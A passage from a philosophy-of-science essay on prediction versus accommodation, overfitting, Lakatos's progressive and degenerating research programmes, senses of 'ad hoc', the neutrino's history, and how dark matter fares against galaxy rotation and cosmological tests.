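Use-novelty leaves open why we should care how someone arrived at a theory if we can inspect it and see how well it fits. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), answer that building a theory to fit known data risks overfitting. All measurements contain errors, so a hypothesis that matches them exactly has matched the errors too, which makes its later predictions worse. In the spring example, the curve bends to fit every error of a tenth of a centimetre, so it predicts a stretch of 12 centimetres at 5 kilograms, where a real spring would probably stretch about 10.

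They measure the danger with a formula that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It estimates how well a type of hypothesis will predict new data:

Score = log(probability of the data on the best-fitting version) − number of parameters

Suppose the errors in the spring measurements follow a normal distribution with a spread of 0.1 centimetres. The best straight line loses about 1 point for slightly missing some measurements and 1 for its single parameter. The curve loses no points for misfit but 4 for its parameters. The line therefore scores about 2 points higher, and we should expect it to predict better.

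Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers. If we know both theories and can calculate their scores, it doesn't matter which scientist made predictions. If we don't know the theories or how the scientists chose them, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie.

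On this account, a successful prediction is a sign of a good theory and has no value of its own. This justifies Popper's requirement in practice, because outsiders rarely know how many adjustments went into a theory, and testing it on new data exposes overfitting even when they don't. But it doesn't justify his stronger view that fitting known facts counts for nothing. Someone who measures a desk and then says it is about 150 centimetres wide has fitted a hypothesis to known data, and the measurement still supports it.

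Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that the argument concerns the step from raw measurements to a pattern, such as the true curve behind some scattered points. It applies much less to the step from a pattern to its explanation. Mercury's excess of 43 arcseconds was real, so astronomers had not overfitted in measuring it, but the planet they proposed to explain it did not exist.

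### What did the theorist use?

Use-novelty also depends on how a theory was devised, which may be impossible to find out. Musgrave objected that two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes, one using a certain fact and the other not. The fact would then support the theory for the second scientist but not for the first, which is absurd.

Carrier thinks the problem is worse, because historians often cannot reconstruct how even one scientist arrived at a theory. His example is Antoine Lavoisier, who explained burning as combination with oxygen. Historians have variously traced the theory to another chemist's work on sulphur and phosphorus, the disappearance of heated diamonds, the release of gas from metal ores, the nature of acids, and the weight that metals gain when heated in air. The weight gain supports Lavoisier's theory if he started from the release of gas, but not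 if he started from the weight gain itself. Nobody should have to settle that dispute before deciding whether the evidence supports the oxygen theory.

Theorists sometimes say which observations they designed a theory to fit. Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983 that Newton's laws fail at very small accelerations, and he acknowledged designing his theory so that stars in the outer parts of a galaxy all orbit at about the same speed, as astronomers had observed. Merritt (2021), in *Cosmological realism*, therefore looks for support in the theory's other consequences.

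Worrall later asked whether the fact was needed to build the theory, whatever the theorist did. The spring's four-parameter curve needs all four measurements, however someone arrived at it. This makes support a matter of logic, so two people with the same theory always have the same evidence for it. Crupi (2025), in *Proofs and Research Programmes*, adopts a similar definition to avoid relying on what went on in a scientist's mind.

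Crupi defends the early followers of Copernicus by asking whether a fact was needed to construct the theory, rather than whether it was already known. In Copernicus's system, planets sometimes appear to move backwards because the Earth overtakes them or they overtake it, whereas Ptolemy had to adjust their epicycles to match. The backward motion had been known since antiquity, so it was not new in Popper's sense, and many historians conclude that Kepler and Galileo were merely lucky to have chosen the right side by 1600. By the criterion Crupi uses, they had a good reason for their choice. Carrier notes that few astronomers adopted the theory before telescopes revealed the phases of Venus, which suggests that most of them wanted a prediction that was new in Popper's sense.

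Carrier mainly objects that Worrall's approach is clear only for adjustable numbers and leaves most of the history of science undecided. He proposes that a hypothesis should explain at least two independent facts that its rival does not. General relativity meets this condition because it explains Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. The condition is easier to check because it requires no knowledge of the theorist, but it brings back the dependence on a rival that weakened Musgrave's definition.

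Even adjustable numbers cause difficulty when different data disagree about their value. Merritt points out that the amount of lithium in old stars and a count of the matter in the nearby universe both put the number cosmologists use for the density of ordinary matter between 0.011 and 0.016. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, gives 0.022, and cosmologists have used this value since about 2002. The standard model predicts too much lithium with the higher value and gets the microwave background wrong with the lower one. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, also gives about 0.022, which is a good reason to prefer the higher value. Use-novelty doesn't settle which data should fix the number, but the data not used to fix it still test the model, and so far the model has failed the lithium test.

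## Progressive and degenerating changes to a theory

One failed prediction, like the one about lithium, seldom ends a theory, because scientists go on modifying it. Lakatos (1970), a philosopher who taught alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, therefore judged a series of modifications together in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He thought it was a mistake to call a theory scientific or unscientific on its own, because that depends on what it adds to the theory before it.

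In a series T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each theory comes from the previous one when someone adds or reinterprets an assumption to deal with a failed prediction. Each must also keep whatever its predecessor got right. Lakatos then defined three terms:

- A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new fact, one that its predecessor made improbable or ruled out.
- It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions.
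- It is progressive if it is both, and degenerating if it is not.

Theoretical progress corresponds to Popper's demand for independent testability, applied to every step in the series, and empirical progress corresponds to his demand for success. Lakatos was more lenient than Popper about success. He wanted every modification to predict something new, but thought it enough for a new prediction to succeed "every now and then".

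Lakatos also changed what it means to refute a theory. For him, scientists have falsified a theory T only when they have a rival that explains everything T explained, makes additional predictions, and has had some of them confirmed. By this definition, Mercury's orbit falsified Newton's theory only after 1915, when general relativity explained the discrepancy that Le Verrier had calculated in 1859 and made other predictions that succeeded.

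Merritt's *Gravitational Epistemology* quotes a 1971 definition by Lakatos, under which a programme is also stagnating if it only explains facts that a rival programme predicted and discovered. A theory with enough adjustable parts can often catch up with its rivals in this way, but Lakatos gave it no credit.

### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos admitted that his definitions, like Popper's demand for success, do not rule out adding an unrelated hypothesis whose prediction happens to succeed. He therefore required the theories in a series to belong to one research programme.

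A research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. It also has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the number and masses of the planets and the theory of the telescope. When a prediction fails, the supporters change the belt and keep the core. Le Verrier did this for both Uranus and Mercury.

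A programme also has a plan for developing the belt, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. In his example, Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed Sun. His own third law rules this out, because the planet must pull on the Sun too, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies a size, made them spin and worked out how the planets disturb one another. He made most of these changes because he knew the earlier models were too simple, not because observations had contradicted them. Lakatos concluded that a scientist with a good plan can reasonably ignore many failed predictions for a time.

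The plan is Lakatos's version of Popper's demand for a unifying idea. It is more definite than Popper's demand because we can ask whether a new hypothesis is the kind of change the plan called for. But scientists rarely write such plans down, and Lakatos often reconstructed them afterwards. He conceded that some of his history described what ought to have happened and put the actual events in footnotes. The historian Thomas Kuhn objected that a historian would not include in the narrative a report he knew to be false.

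The hard core seems to conflict with Popper's view that scientists should say in advance what would make them give up a theory. Popper had complained that psychoanalysts could not do this. In 1971 Lakatos replied that a follower of Newton could scarcely do it either, although Popper regarded Newton's theory as excellent science. Lakatos thought Newton's programme differed from psychoanalysis because it kept predicting new facts. If a programme stops doing so, its supporters may have to abandon the core as well.

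Bamford thinks this makes science look more dogmatic than it is. According to him, Lakatos thought major theories were constantly under threat of refutation, and so concluded that scientists must decide to defend them. Bamford argues that astronomers in 1846 needed no such decision, because they had assumed there was no other planet only for convenience, and it was rational to doubt that assumption first. His explanation does not cover cases in which scientists keep the core even though the assumptions in the belt are well supported.

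### Three senses of ad hoc

Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc, and each corresponds to one of Popper's requirements.

| Sense | What is wrong with the hypothesis | Requirement it fails | Lakatos's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ad hoc₁ | It predicts nothing new | Independent testability | Galileo's idea that bodies on Earth naturally move in circles |
| ad hoc₂ | It predicts new facts, but none of the predictions succeeds | Success in new and severe tests | The 1924 theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater |
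| ad hoc₃ | It does not belong to any programme's plan | A unifying idea | Planck's first radiation formula |

In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the amount of light of each wavelength that a hot body emits. It agreed with the measurements, so it was not ad hoc in either of the first two senses. But he had arrived at it partly by guesswork and had no theory behind it. He later wrote that a formula found by lucky intuition, however accurate, could have only formal significance. He began looking for its physical meaning on the day he formulated it, and this led him to the hypothesis that bodies emit and absorb energy in fixed amounts, called quanta.

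Another case comes from the last years of Bohr's early theory of the atom. For a rotating molecule of two atoms, the theory predicted light with these frequencies:

ν = (h/8π²I)[(m + 1)² − m²]

Here h is Planck's constant, I measures how hard the molecule is to turn, and m is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The bracket, (m + 1)² − m², equals 2m + 1, so the frequencies should be 1, 3, 5 and so on times h/8π²I, but the measurements disagreed. Physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1), and therefore (m + 1)² with (m + 1)(m + 2). The bracket became 2(m + 1), which gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, and these values fitted the measurements.

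Lakatos called the change "sadly ad hoc" without saying in which sense. The third sense seems to fit best, because anyone could test the new formula on other molecules, but nothing in Bohr's theory gave a reason for the change. Wave mechanics, which replaced Bohr's theory, later yielded m(m + 1) without a special assumption.

### How to classify a modification

To classify a modification by these definitions, we can ask five questions:

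1. What did it add to the theory, and does the addition fit the rest of the programme?
2. What does the modified theory forbid that the old one allowed?
3. Which data did its authors use to fix its free parts?
4. Which later result could have gone against it?
5. Did that result go against it?

The change is theoretically progressive if the modified theory forbids something new. Otherwise it is degenerating, and we can stop at the second question. The third question excludes data that are not use-novel. A theoretically progressive change is also empirically progressive if the theory then passes a test it could have failed.

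Some modifications fall between these cases because nobody has tested them yet. Lakatos's definition, taken literally, makes them degenerating, since observation has not confirmed any of their predictions. But he also accepted a change as scientific if it was theoretically progressive, and he noted that confirmation may take indefinitely long. It therefore seems fairer to leave the verdict open until someone tests them.

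### The neutrino, 1930 to 1956

In beta decay, a nucleus with one definite energy turns into a nucleus with another, so the emitted electrons should all have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that they have a continuous range of energies. For years nobody connected this with the conservation of energy. In 1922 Lise Meitner suggested that some of the electrons came from the outer part of the atom, while Charles Ellis thought they all came from the nucleus. Experiments favoured Ellis, which left the missing energy unexplained. Bohr came to think that energy might not be conserved in each decay.

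Pauli kept the conservation laws. He sent his proposal in a joking letter to a conference in Tübingen in December 1930. He mentioned it in a public lecture in Pasadena in 1931 but was too unsure of it to let anyone publish the lecture.

Pauli added one unseen particle, with no charge and very little mass, which leaves the nucleus together with the electron. In Lakatos's terms, Pauli kept the conservation of energy as the hard core and changed the protective belt, whereas Bohr was ready to change the core.

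The neutrino hypothesis added a new prohibition, that no electron can have more energy than Q, the fixed amount that the electron and the neutrino share. The range of electron energies must therefore stop sharply at an upper limit. If energy balances only on average over many decays, there is no reason to expect a sharp limit.

Pauli proposed his particle to explain both the electron energies and a puzzle about nitrogen. Physicists then believed that a nitrogen nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons, which makes 21 particles, but it behaved like a nucleus with an even number. If each of the 7 electrons had one of Pauli's particles beside it, the total would be 28. Lakatos thought that solving two problems with one idea would have satisfied the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, but he himself wanted the prediction of a new fact. Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932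 soon solved the nitrogen puzzle in a different way.

The neutrino was ad hoc in 1931 in the everyday sense, because Pauli proposed it only to remove known difficulties. It was not ad hoc₁, since it implied the upper limit. Nor was it clearly ad hoc₂, because nobody had yet tested its new predictions. By Popper's rule it deserved a test but was not yet an advance.

Ellis and Nevill Mott addressed the upper limit in 1933, and in 1934 Ellis's student Henderson showed that the experiments supported it. This was the neutrino hypothesis's first success, and the test was fairly severe because Bohr and several other leading physicists doubted that energy was conserved in the nucleus. Bohr was unimpressed because, according to Lakatos, supporters of a theory without strict conservation could have added a hypothesis to account for the limit.

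Enrico Fermi then built the neutrino into a theory of beta decay based on the new quantum mechanics. His theory predicted how the electrons' energies would be distributed, but the prediction disagreed with the data on radium E, the substance that experimenters had studied most. Radium E later turned out to be unusual, and Fermi's theory worked very well for other nuclei, but physicists could not know this until they could make many artificial radioactive nuclei.

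In 1936 Robert Shankland reported an experiment on the scattering of light quanta that seemed to show that energy is not conserved in single collisions. Paul Dirac welcomed the result and ridiculed the neutrino as an unobservable particle invented to make the energy balance. If Shankland had been right, Pauli's reason for proposing the neutrino would have disappeared. But Jacobsen repeated the experiment at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen and got a result that contradicted Shankland's, and Bohr came out in favour of the neutrino.

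Nobody had yet detected a neutrino. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls had calculated in 1934 that neutrinos pass through matter so easily that there was no practical way of observing them. They had not foreseen nuclear reactors, which emit neutrinos in enormous numbers. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a reactor in South Carolina. When such a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino) hits a proton, the proton becomes a neutron and emits a positron, the electron's antiparticle. Cowan and Reines looked for a flash of light from the positron, followed a few microseconds later by another when a nucleus captured the neutron.

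| Date | New evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–31 | None that Pauli had not used | Theoretically progressive, untested |
| 1934 | Electron energies have an upper limit | Empirically progressive |
| 1934–36 | Radium E disagrees with Fermi's theory; Shankland's result, soon contradicted | In trouble, but not refuted |
| 1956 | Cowan and Reines detect the particle | Empirically progressive, by a much more severe test |

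Lakatos, however, doubted whether Fermi's programme was progressive between 1936 and 1950, and in 1970 he thought the verdict on the later period was still not clear. It is hard to see why the detection did not settle the later verdict, since few predictions in physics had seemed less likely to succeed. His doubt about the earlier years is easier to understand, because for a long time the hypothesis had more promise than results.

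### The objection that the verdict never binds

Anyone who had given up the neutrino in 1936 would have been wrong, and evidence for other programmes has taken much longer to arrive. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, so that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's is about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared the idea baseless. About fifty years later, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can differ in weight although no chemical method separates them. Ordinary chlorine has a fractional weight because it is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

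Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He held that the only sufficient reason to drop a programme, however many failures it has had, is a rival that explains its successes and predicts more. Even then, he thought, the beaten programme may recover.

In his 1970 essay *Consolations for the Specialist*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend agreed that scientists may keep a theory that conflicts with the evidence, because theories can improve, experimenters make mistakes, and the sciences a test relies on may be less advanced than the theory. For example, Copernicus's theory and the telescope arrived well before anyone had a suitable theory of how the eye works. Scientists took about twenty-five years to explain why Dayton Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment had given a different result.

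But Feyerabend thought that these reasons undermine Lakatos's standards. If a degenerating programme may always recover, calling it degenerating gives nobody a reason to leave it unless there is a time limit. Any time limit would be arbitrary, because if scientists may wait ten years, there is no clear reason why they may not wait eleven. Feyerabend concluded that without a time limit the standards were little more than decoration.

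Lakatos replied in his 1971 essay that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He wanted each programme's record to be public, and he thought that journals could then refuse papers from degenerating programmes and foundations could refuse to fund them.

The reply is consistent, but it means that the rule no longer tells an individual scientist when to stop. Editors and foundations also still face Feyerabend's problem of deciding how long to wait. The rule remains useful, because judging the record so far does not require a time limit. By 1908 Vulcan had failed every test that astronomers could devise, while Neptune had passed its test on the first night. An astronomer could still hope that Vulcan would be found, but could not honestly say that the two hypotheses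 had done equally well.

### Ad hoc as a lack of coherence

Some philosophers think that being ad hoc has little to do with predictions. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, for instance, classes a solution as ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it fails to diagnose the problem. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, proposes that a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from contrary data is ad hoc if two conditions hold:

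- The data are evidence for the hypothesis.
- Neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe the hypothesis rather than its denial.

The reason has to be theoretical, and the theory that supplies it must itself have empirical support.

Schindler gives the example of Mercury, which never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus, which never appears more than 47. To explain this in Ptolemy's system, astronomers had to assume that the centre of each planet's epicycle stays on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Nothing else in the system required this, so the assumption was ad hoc. In Copernicus's system the two planets cannot appear far from the Sun because they move inside the Earth's orbit. But Copernicus also had to assume that the stars are much farther away than people believed, to explain why they do not seem to shift as the Earth moves.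 Schindler counts that assumption as ad hoc, although it was true, because it did not cohere with the accepted theories.

In *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, Duerr and Wolf apply this account to cosmology and judge changes to the law of gravity to be more ad hoc than dark matter.

The account and a test by prediction can give different results, as with the Higgs mechanism. The mechanism explains how elementary particles get their masses from a field that fills all space, and it predicts a further particle, the Higgs boson. Many physicists called the mechanism ad hoc. The theory does not specify the masses, so physicists have to take them from experiments. The boson's mass also depends on two quantities that must cancel to about one part in 10³⁴, and nobody knows why they should.

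Physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012. The mechanism had now made a striking new prediction that succeeded, so it was progressive by Lakatos's definitions. Schindler reports that Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2014), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the higgs mechanism*, concluded that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc because it had gained independent support. He disagrees, because the discovery did not explain the masses or the cancellation.

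Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. The discovery is a good reason to believe that the boson exists and that the mechanism is at least roughly correct, while the unexplained numbers are a good reason to look for a deeper theory that would explain them.

Coherence cannot replace testing a hypothesis's predictions, however. Schindler holds that Neptune was not ad hoc even before Galle found it, because Newton's mechanics gave astronomers good reason to expect another planet once they knew that Uranus had departed from its predicted orbit. By the same reasoning, Pauli's neutrino was not ad hoc in 1931, because the conservation of energy gave a reason to expect it. But Newton's mechanics gave equally good reason to expect Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit. On Schindler's account, Vulcan was therefore no more ad hoc than Neptune, and astronomers could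 tell the two hypotheses apart only by looking for the planets.

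## Dark matter judged by its predictions for galaxies and the early universe

In the 1970s Newton's law of gravity failed a test in galaxies. Astronomers kept the law and inferred unseen matter, as Le Verrier had done for Uranus and Mercury.

### Orbital speeds that should fall

The stars and gas in a disc galaxy such as the Milky Way move in nearly circular orbits. A star at distance r from the centre with speed V accelerates towards the centre at V²/r, and the galaxy's gravity has to supply this acceleration. If we treat the galaxy as a sphere, which simplifies the mathematics without changing the argument, gravity supplies GM(r)/r². Here M(r) is the mass inside the star's orbit and G is Newton's gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives the predicted speed:

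V = √(GM(r)/r)

Beyond the visible part of the galaxy, the mass M(r) within radius r should stop growing, so a star four times as far out should move half as fast. Vera Rubin, Albert Bosma and others found instead that the speeds stay roughly constant far from the centre. According to Merritt's *Cosmology and convention* (2017), the discrepancy in the Milky Way begins about 20,000 light years from the centre, closer in than the Sun.

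The same formula, turned round, gives the mass needed to explain any measured speed:

M(r) = V²r/G

The table applies it to an invented galaxy whose visible matter has the mass of 75 billion Suns, nearly all of it within 30,000 light years of the centre. The last two rows replace the constant speed with one that nobody would expect.

| Distance from the centre (light years) | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
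|---|---|---|---|
| Speed predicted from visible matter (km/s) | 187 | 132 | 94 |
| Measured speed (km/s) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total mass needed (billion Suns) | 86 | 171 | 342 |
| Unseen mass needed (billion Suns) | 11 | 96 | 267 |
| An erratic speed (km/s) | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| Unseen mass needed for it (billion Suns) | 11 | 21 | 460 |

For a constant speed, the total mass grows in proportion to distance, so its density falls as 1/r². Astronomers call such a cloud of dark matter a halo. The erratic speeds need a stranger halo, but it is just as easy to calculate. The calculation fails only if a star moves too slowly, for example at less than 94 km/s at 120,000 light years, because unseen matter cannot have negative mass.

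### Merritt's case against dark matter

This calculation assumes, roughly as Merritt puts it, that wherever the motions in a galaxy disagree with Newton's laws, gravity from dark matter accounts for the difference. Before astronomers adopted this halo hypothesis, Newton's law and the assumption that all matter is visible allowed only one set of speeds for each galaxy, whereas the halo hypothesis allows almost any set. By Popper's 1934 rule, adding it therefore made the theory harder to refute, much as an exception for Mercury would have.

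Merritt adds that the measured speeds cannot support the halo hypothesis either, because astronomers use them to work out where the dark matter is, and Worrall's principle rules out using a fact twice.

The motion of stars near the Sun could also, in principle, test a halo. These stars bob up and down through the disc of the Milky Way, and their motion depends on how much matter is nearby. Astronomers could calculate the local density of dark matter from the galaxy's orbital speeds and check it against the bobbing. The astrophysicist John Bahcall began in 1984 with a spherical halo, which implies a definite local density, but he treated that density as adjustable. Merritt reports that later researchers also changed the halo's shape, which alters the density near the Sun but not the orbital speeds in the disc. One group found nearly twice the usual local density in 2012 and took this as a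 sign that the usual figure was too low.

Most cosmologists also hold that dark matter consists of elementary particles. This hypothesis has the new consequence that some of the particles must be passing through every laboratory on Earth. But nobody knows how strongly they interact with ordinary matter, so an experiment that finds nothing shows only that the interaction is weaker than the experiment could detect. Merritt compares this with Popper's account of atoms. For a long time nobody could refute the claim that atoms exist, because its defenders could always say that atoms were too small to detect. Merritt concludes that dark matter has not yet met the third requirement, success in new and severe tests.

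Merritt also denies that computer simulations of galaxies supply the missing predictions. A simulation starts with nearly uniform dark matter and gas in the early universe and calculates how gravity gathers them into galaxies. It cannot follow individual exploding stars, so researchers represent the explosions with an adjustable number, such as the fraction of their energy that passes to the surrounding gas. Merritt points out that researchers choose these numbers to reproduce known properties of galaxies, sometimes after years of refinement. The simulations also describe typical galaxies and cannot predict the orbital speeds in any particular one.

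His clearest example concerns the small galaxies that orbit the Milky Way. Simulations produced up to a hundred small clumps of dark matter for every small galaxy astronomers had found. Simulators then proposed that most clumps never formed stars, and explained this with different processes for clumps of different sizes.

Duerr and Wolf answer that such mismatches do not refute dark matter, because astronomers understand the behaviour of gas and stars too poorly. This is reasonable, but the same uncertainty means that a match simulators reached by adjusting the gas can't count for much in dark matter's favour. Duerr and Wolf also concede that the orbital speeds would not be compelling evidence by themselves, since Milgrom's rival theory predicts them from visible matter alone. Merritt's argument about the halo hypothesis therefore seems correct.

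### Dark matter in the whole universe

Duerr and Wolf have a better reply for dark matter in general. No law of physics requires matter to give off light, and physicists already know of neutrinos, which do not. So the assumption that all matter is visible was a convenience, like the assumption that Uranus was the last planet. They argue that a hypothesis about matter detected only through its gravity can still be tested independently if that gravity has effects in several unrelated situations.

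In the 1980s, scientists pursued dark matter more than changes to the law of gravity. *Why did the dark matter hypothesis supersede modified gravity in the 1980s?* (2025) argues that one reason was that dark matter promised to solve several problems at once, including the origin of galaxies. The cosmic microwave background is nearly the same temperature in every direction, which shows that matter in the early universe was spread very evenly. Ordinary matter alone could not have clumped into galaxies quickly enough from such an even start, partly because the pressure of light held it apart. Light does not exert this pressure on dark matter, so dark matter could begin clumping earlier and then pull in the ordinary matter.

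The American cosmologist Jim Peebles proposed the version now in use in 1982. It can be called the cosmological hypothesis, and it has three parts:

- Dark matter is cold, meaning that it moved slowly when structures began to form.
- It is nearly collisionless, so clouds of it pass through each other and through gas almost undisturbed.
- It started out nearly uniform, with one average density for the whole universe.

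*The fallacies of ΛCDM falsifications* (Blanchard, 2025) describes how observations ruled out two close relatives of this hypothesis. Dark matter made of neutrinos with masses of a few tens of electronvolts would have moved too fast to clump on small scales, and by 1983 the observed distribution of galaxies had excluded this possibility. In 1990 a survey of galaxies contradicted a model with cold dark matter and enough matter to make space flat. Cosmologists replaced part of the matter with a cosmological constant, a uniform energy of empty space, which gave the standard model that later observations tested. Unlike the halo hypothesis, the cosmological hypothesis has many potential falsifiers.

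When Peebles made his proposal, nobody had measured small-scale variation in the microwave background, though he knew from upper limits that it had to be small. The COBE satellite detected the variation in 1992. It corresponded to clumps of matter 100 to 1,000 times larger than galaxy surveys could then measure reliably. Its strength agreed with the theory to within a factor of order one, which was a new success but not a very precise one.

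### The peaks in the microwave background

For about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, light and ordinary matter formed a single hot fluid. Gravity squeezed the fluid into denser regions and the pressure of the light pushed it out again, creating sound waves. Then atoms formed and the light escaped. The waves that were most compressed or most spread out at that moment left the largest temperature differences, so a graph of temperature variation against size on the sky has a series of peaks.

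The heights of the peaks depend on what the universe contains. Ordinary matter adds weight to the fluid, which strengthens the compressions and lowers the second peak relative to the first. Dark matter continues to pull on the fluid as it rebounds, which keeps the third peak high. With only ordinary matter, each peak would be lower than the one before.

Two accounts disagree about whether theorists predicted these heights. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) credits J. Richard Bond and George Efstathiou with predicting the ratios of the peaks in 1984, long before satellites measured them. Merritt says that no theorist came close to the right heights for the second and third peaks. When the second peak was first measured, around 2000, it was much lower than cosmologists expected, and they had to raise their estimate of the density of ordinary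 matter to fit it.

Both accounts can be largely right, because Bond and Efstathiou's theory needs the densities as inputs to calculate the heights of the peaks. Cosmologists used the second peak to set the density of ordinary matter and the third to help set the density of dark matter. By Worrall's principle, these heights therefore provide little support, although deuterium independently supports the higher density of ordinary matter.

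The later peaks are a better test because the model has only six adjustable numbers, and the first few peaks already constrain most of them. In 2025 the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile published measurements that nearly doubled the range of scales measured accurately. Blanchard calls this an excellent Popperian test because the model, fitted to earlier data, had already predicted what the telescope would find, and the results agreed. The measurements were use-novel, and the test was fairly severe because they ruled out many of the possibilities allowed by rival models that modify the early universe.

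Merritt replies that cosmologists protected the model by adding parameters as the data improved. Around 2001 they assumed that the initial clumps of matter were equally strong on all scales, which means a number called the spectral index equals 1. In 2002 they began to fit this number to the data, and by 2007 some also let it vary with scale. Duerr and Wolf quote a claim that the microwave background needed no additional parameters, but Merritt's example shows that claim is too strong.

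Making the spectral index a free parameter did reduce the model's content. But the index only tilts the graph smoothly, so it cannot produce a peak where the theory has none or move one peak without the others. An index that varies with scale did not become part of the standard model, which *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) still defines with six parameters. Merritt's objection therefore weakens the evidence from the early measurements much more than the evidence from 2025.

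### The peak in galaxy clustering

The sound waves also affected the distribution of galaxies. A wave carried ordinary matter outward from each dense spot until the light escaped and the wave stopped, leaving a faint shell of extra matter around the spot. Galaxies later formed slightly more often at the spot and in the shell. Pairs of galaxies should therefore be a little more common at a separation of nearly 500 million light years than at slightly shorter or longer ones. This excess is called the baryon acoustic peak, because cosmologists call ordinary matter "baryonic".

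Peebles and Jer Yu had worked out the basic physics by 1970, and cosmologists refined the calculation over the next three decades. In 2003 the WMAP satellite mapped the microwave background over the whole sky and fixed the densities of ordinary and dark matter. The model then predicted the galaxy separation at which the peak should appear and how faint it should be. Cosmologists could still adjust one number, which relates the clustering of galaxies to the clustering of all matter, but changing it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak.

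In 2005 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which had measured the distances of many thousands of galaxies, found a peak that nobody had seen before and that matched the prediction almost perfectly. The strength of the peak also tested dark matter. There is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, and it took no part in the waves, so it weakens the peak they left. In a universe with only ordinary matter, the peak would be much stronger.

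This result is new in every sense discussed so far, including Popper's, and the test was severe. Merritt says that no theory successfully predicted the data on galaxy clustering, but the failure he describes was in predicting the low second peak in the microwave background. Cosmologists had already corrected the model for that by 2003, and the 2005 measurement could still have contradicted the corrected model.

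### The bending of the oldest light

Matter between us and the microwave background bends the background's light by a few arcminutes. Blanchard and Jean Schneider worked out this effect in 1987, and astronomers first detected it in 2007. This gravitational lensing slightly blurs the peaks and distorts the pattern on the sky, so astronomers can use it to measure how strongly matter has clumped along the way.

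Once the temperature and polarisation of the microwave background have fixed the model, the amount of lensing follows, with no further number to adjust. In *Unified and consistent structure growth measurements*, Qu, Ge and colleagues (2025) combined results from the Atacama telescope, the South Pole Telescope and the Planck satellite, and found lensing 1.025 ± 0.017 times as strong as predicted. In July 2026, *CMB Lensing Reconstruction Using Two Years of Temperature Data* reported a further measurement from other fields observed by the South Pole Telescope, which also agrees with the model.

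If background knowledge made any strength from zero to twice the prediction equally likely, the probability of a result within 4 per cent of the prediction was 0.04. Popper's ratio, a rough measure of the test's severity, is then about 25. Most of this severity belongs to the first precise measurements. By 2026 astronomers expected the agreement, so finding it again in another part of the sky was a much less severe test.

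The blurring of the peaks in the Planck data looked stronger than the model predicts, by 2 to 3 times the uncertainty (2–3σ). Either an extra parameter for the strength of lensing or a slight curvature of space would have removed the discrepancy. Merritt expects cosmologists to add a parameter in such situations. They used both parameters to measure the discrepancy but kept neither in the standard model. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) shows that the Atacama and South Pole data together agree very well with the predicted blurring, and *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) finds that space is flat.

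Lensing of galaxies by nearer matter fits the model less well. Abbott and colleagues measured the shapes of 140 million galaxies and the positions of 9 million nearer ones. They hid the results from themselves until they had settled the analysis, so that their expectations could not influence it. Matter was slightly less clumped than the microwave background implies. The difference is 2.6σ in the usual measure of clumping, which chance would produce about once in a hundred tries, and 1.8σ when all the model's parameters are compared.

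Most physicists would not call this discrepancy a refutation, and it may disappear as the Planck excess did. The test was still a real one, because the model allowed only a narrow range of results and the measurement fell near the edge of that range. Explaining the discrepancy by a new property of dark matter would be another repair, which would need successful predictions of its own.

### The Bullet Cluster

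The Bullet Cluster consists of two galaxy clusters that have passed through each other. In a large cluster, hot gas outweighs the stars many times over. When clusters collide, their gas clouds run into each other and slow down, but the galaxies are so far apart that most pass by one another. If dark matter is nearly collisionless, it should keep up with the galaxies and leave the gas behind. If there were no unseen matter and gravity followed ordinary matter, most of the gravity would come from where the gas is.

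In 2006, Douglas Clowe and colleagues reported from lensing maps of the Bullet Cluster that its mass lies apart from its gas. This separation follows from the assumption that dark matter is collisionless, which cosmologists had made since the 1980s, and it depends on none of the six parameters of the standard cosmological model. Blanchard argues that a theory gets credit for a result that follows from it, whether or not anyone announced the test beforehand. That agrees with use-novelty, since the result could not have been used to build the theory when nobody knew where the mass was until the lensing work began.

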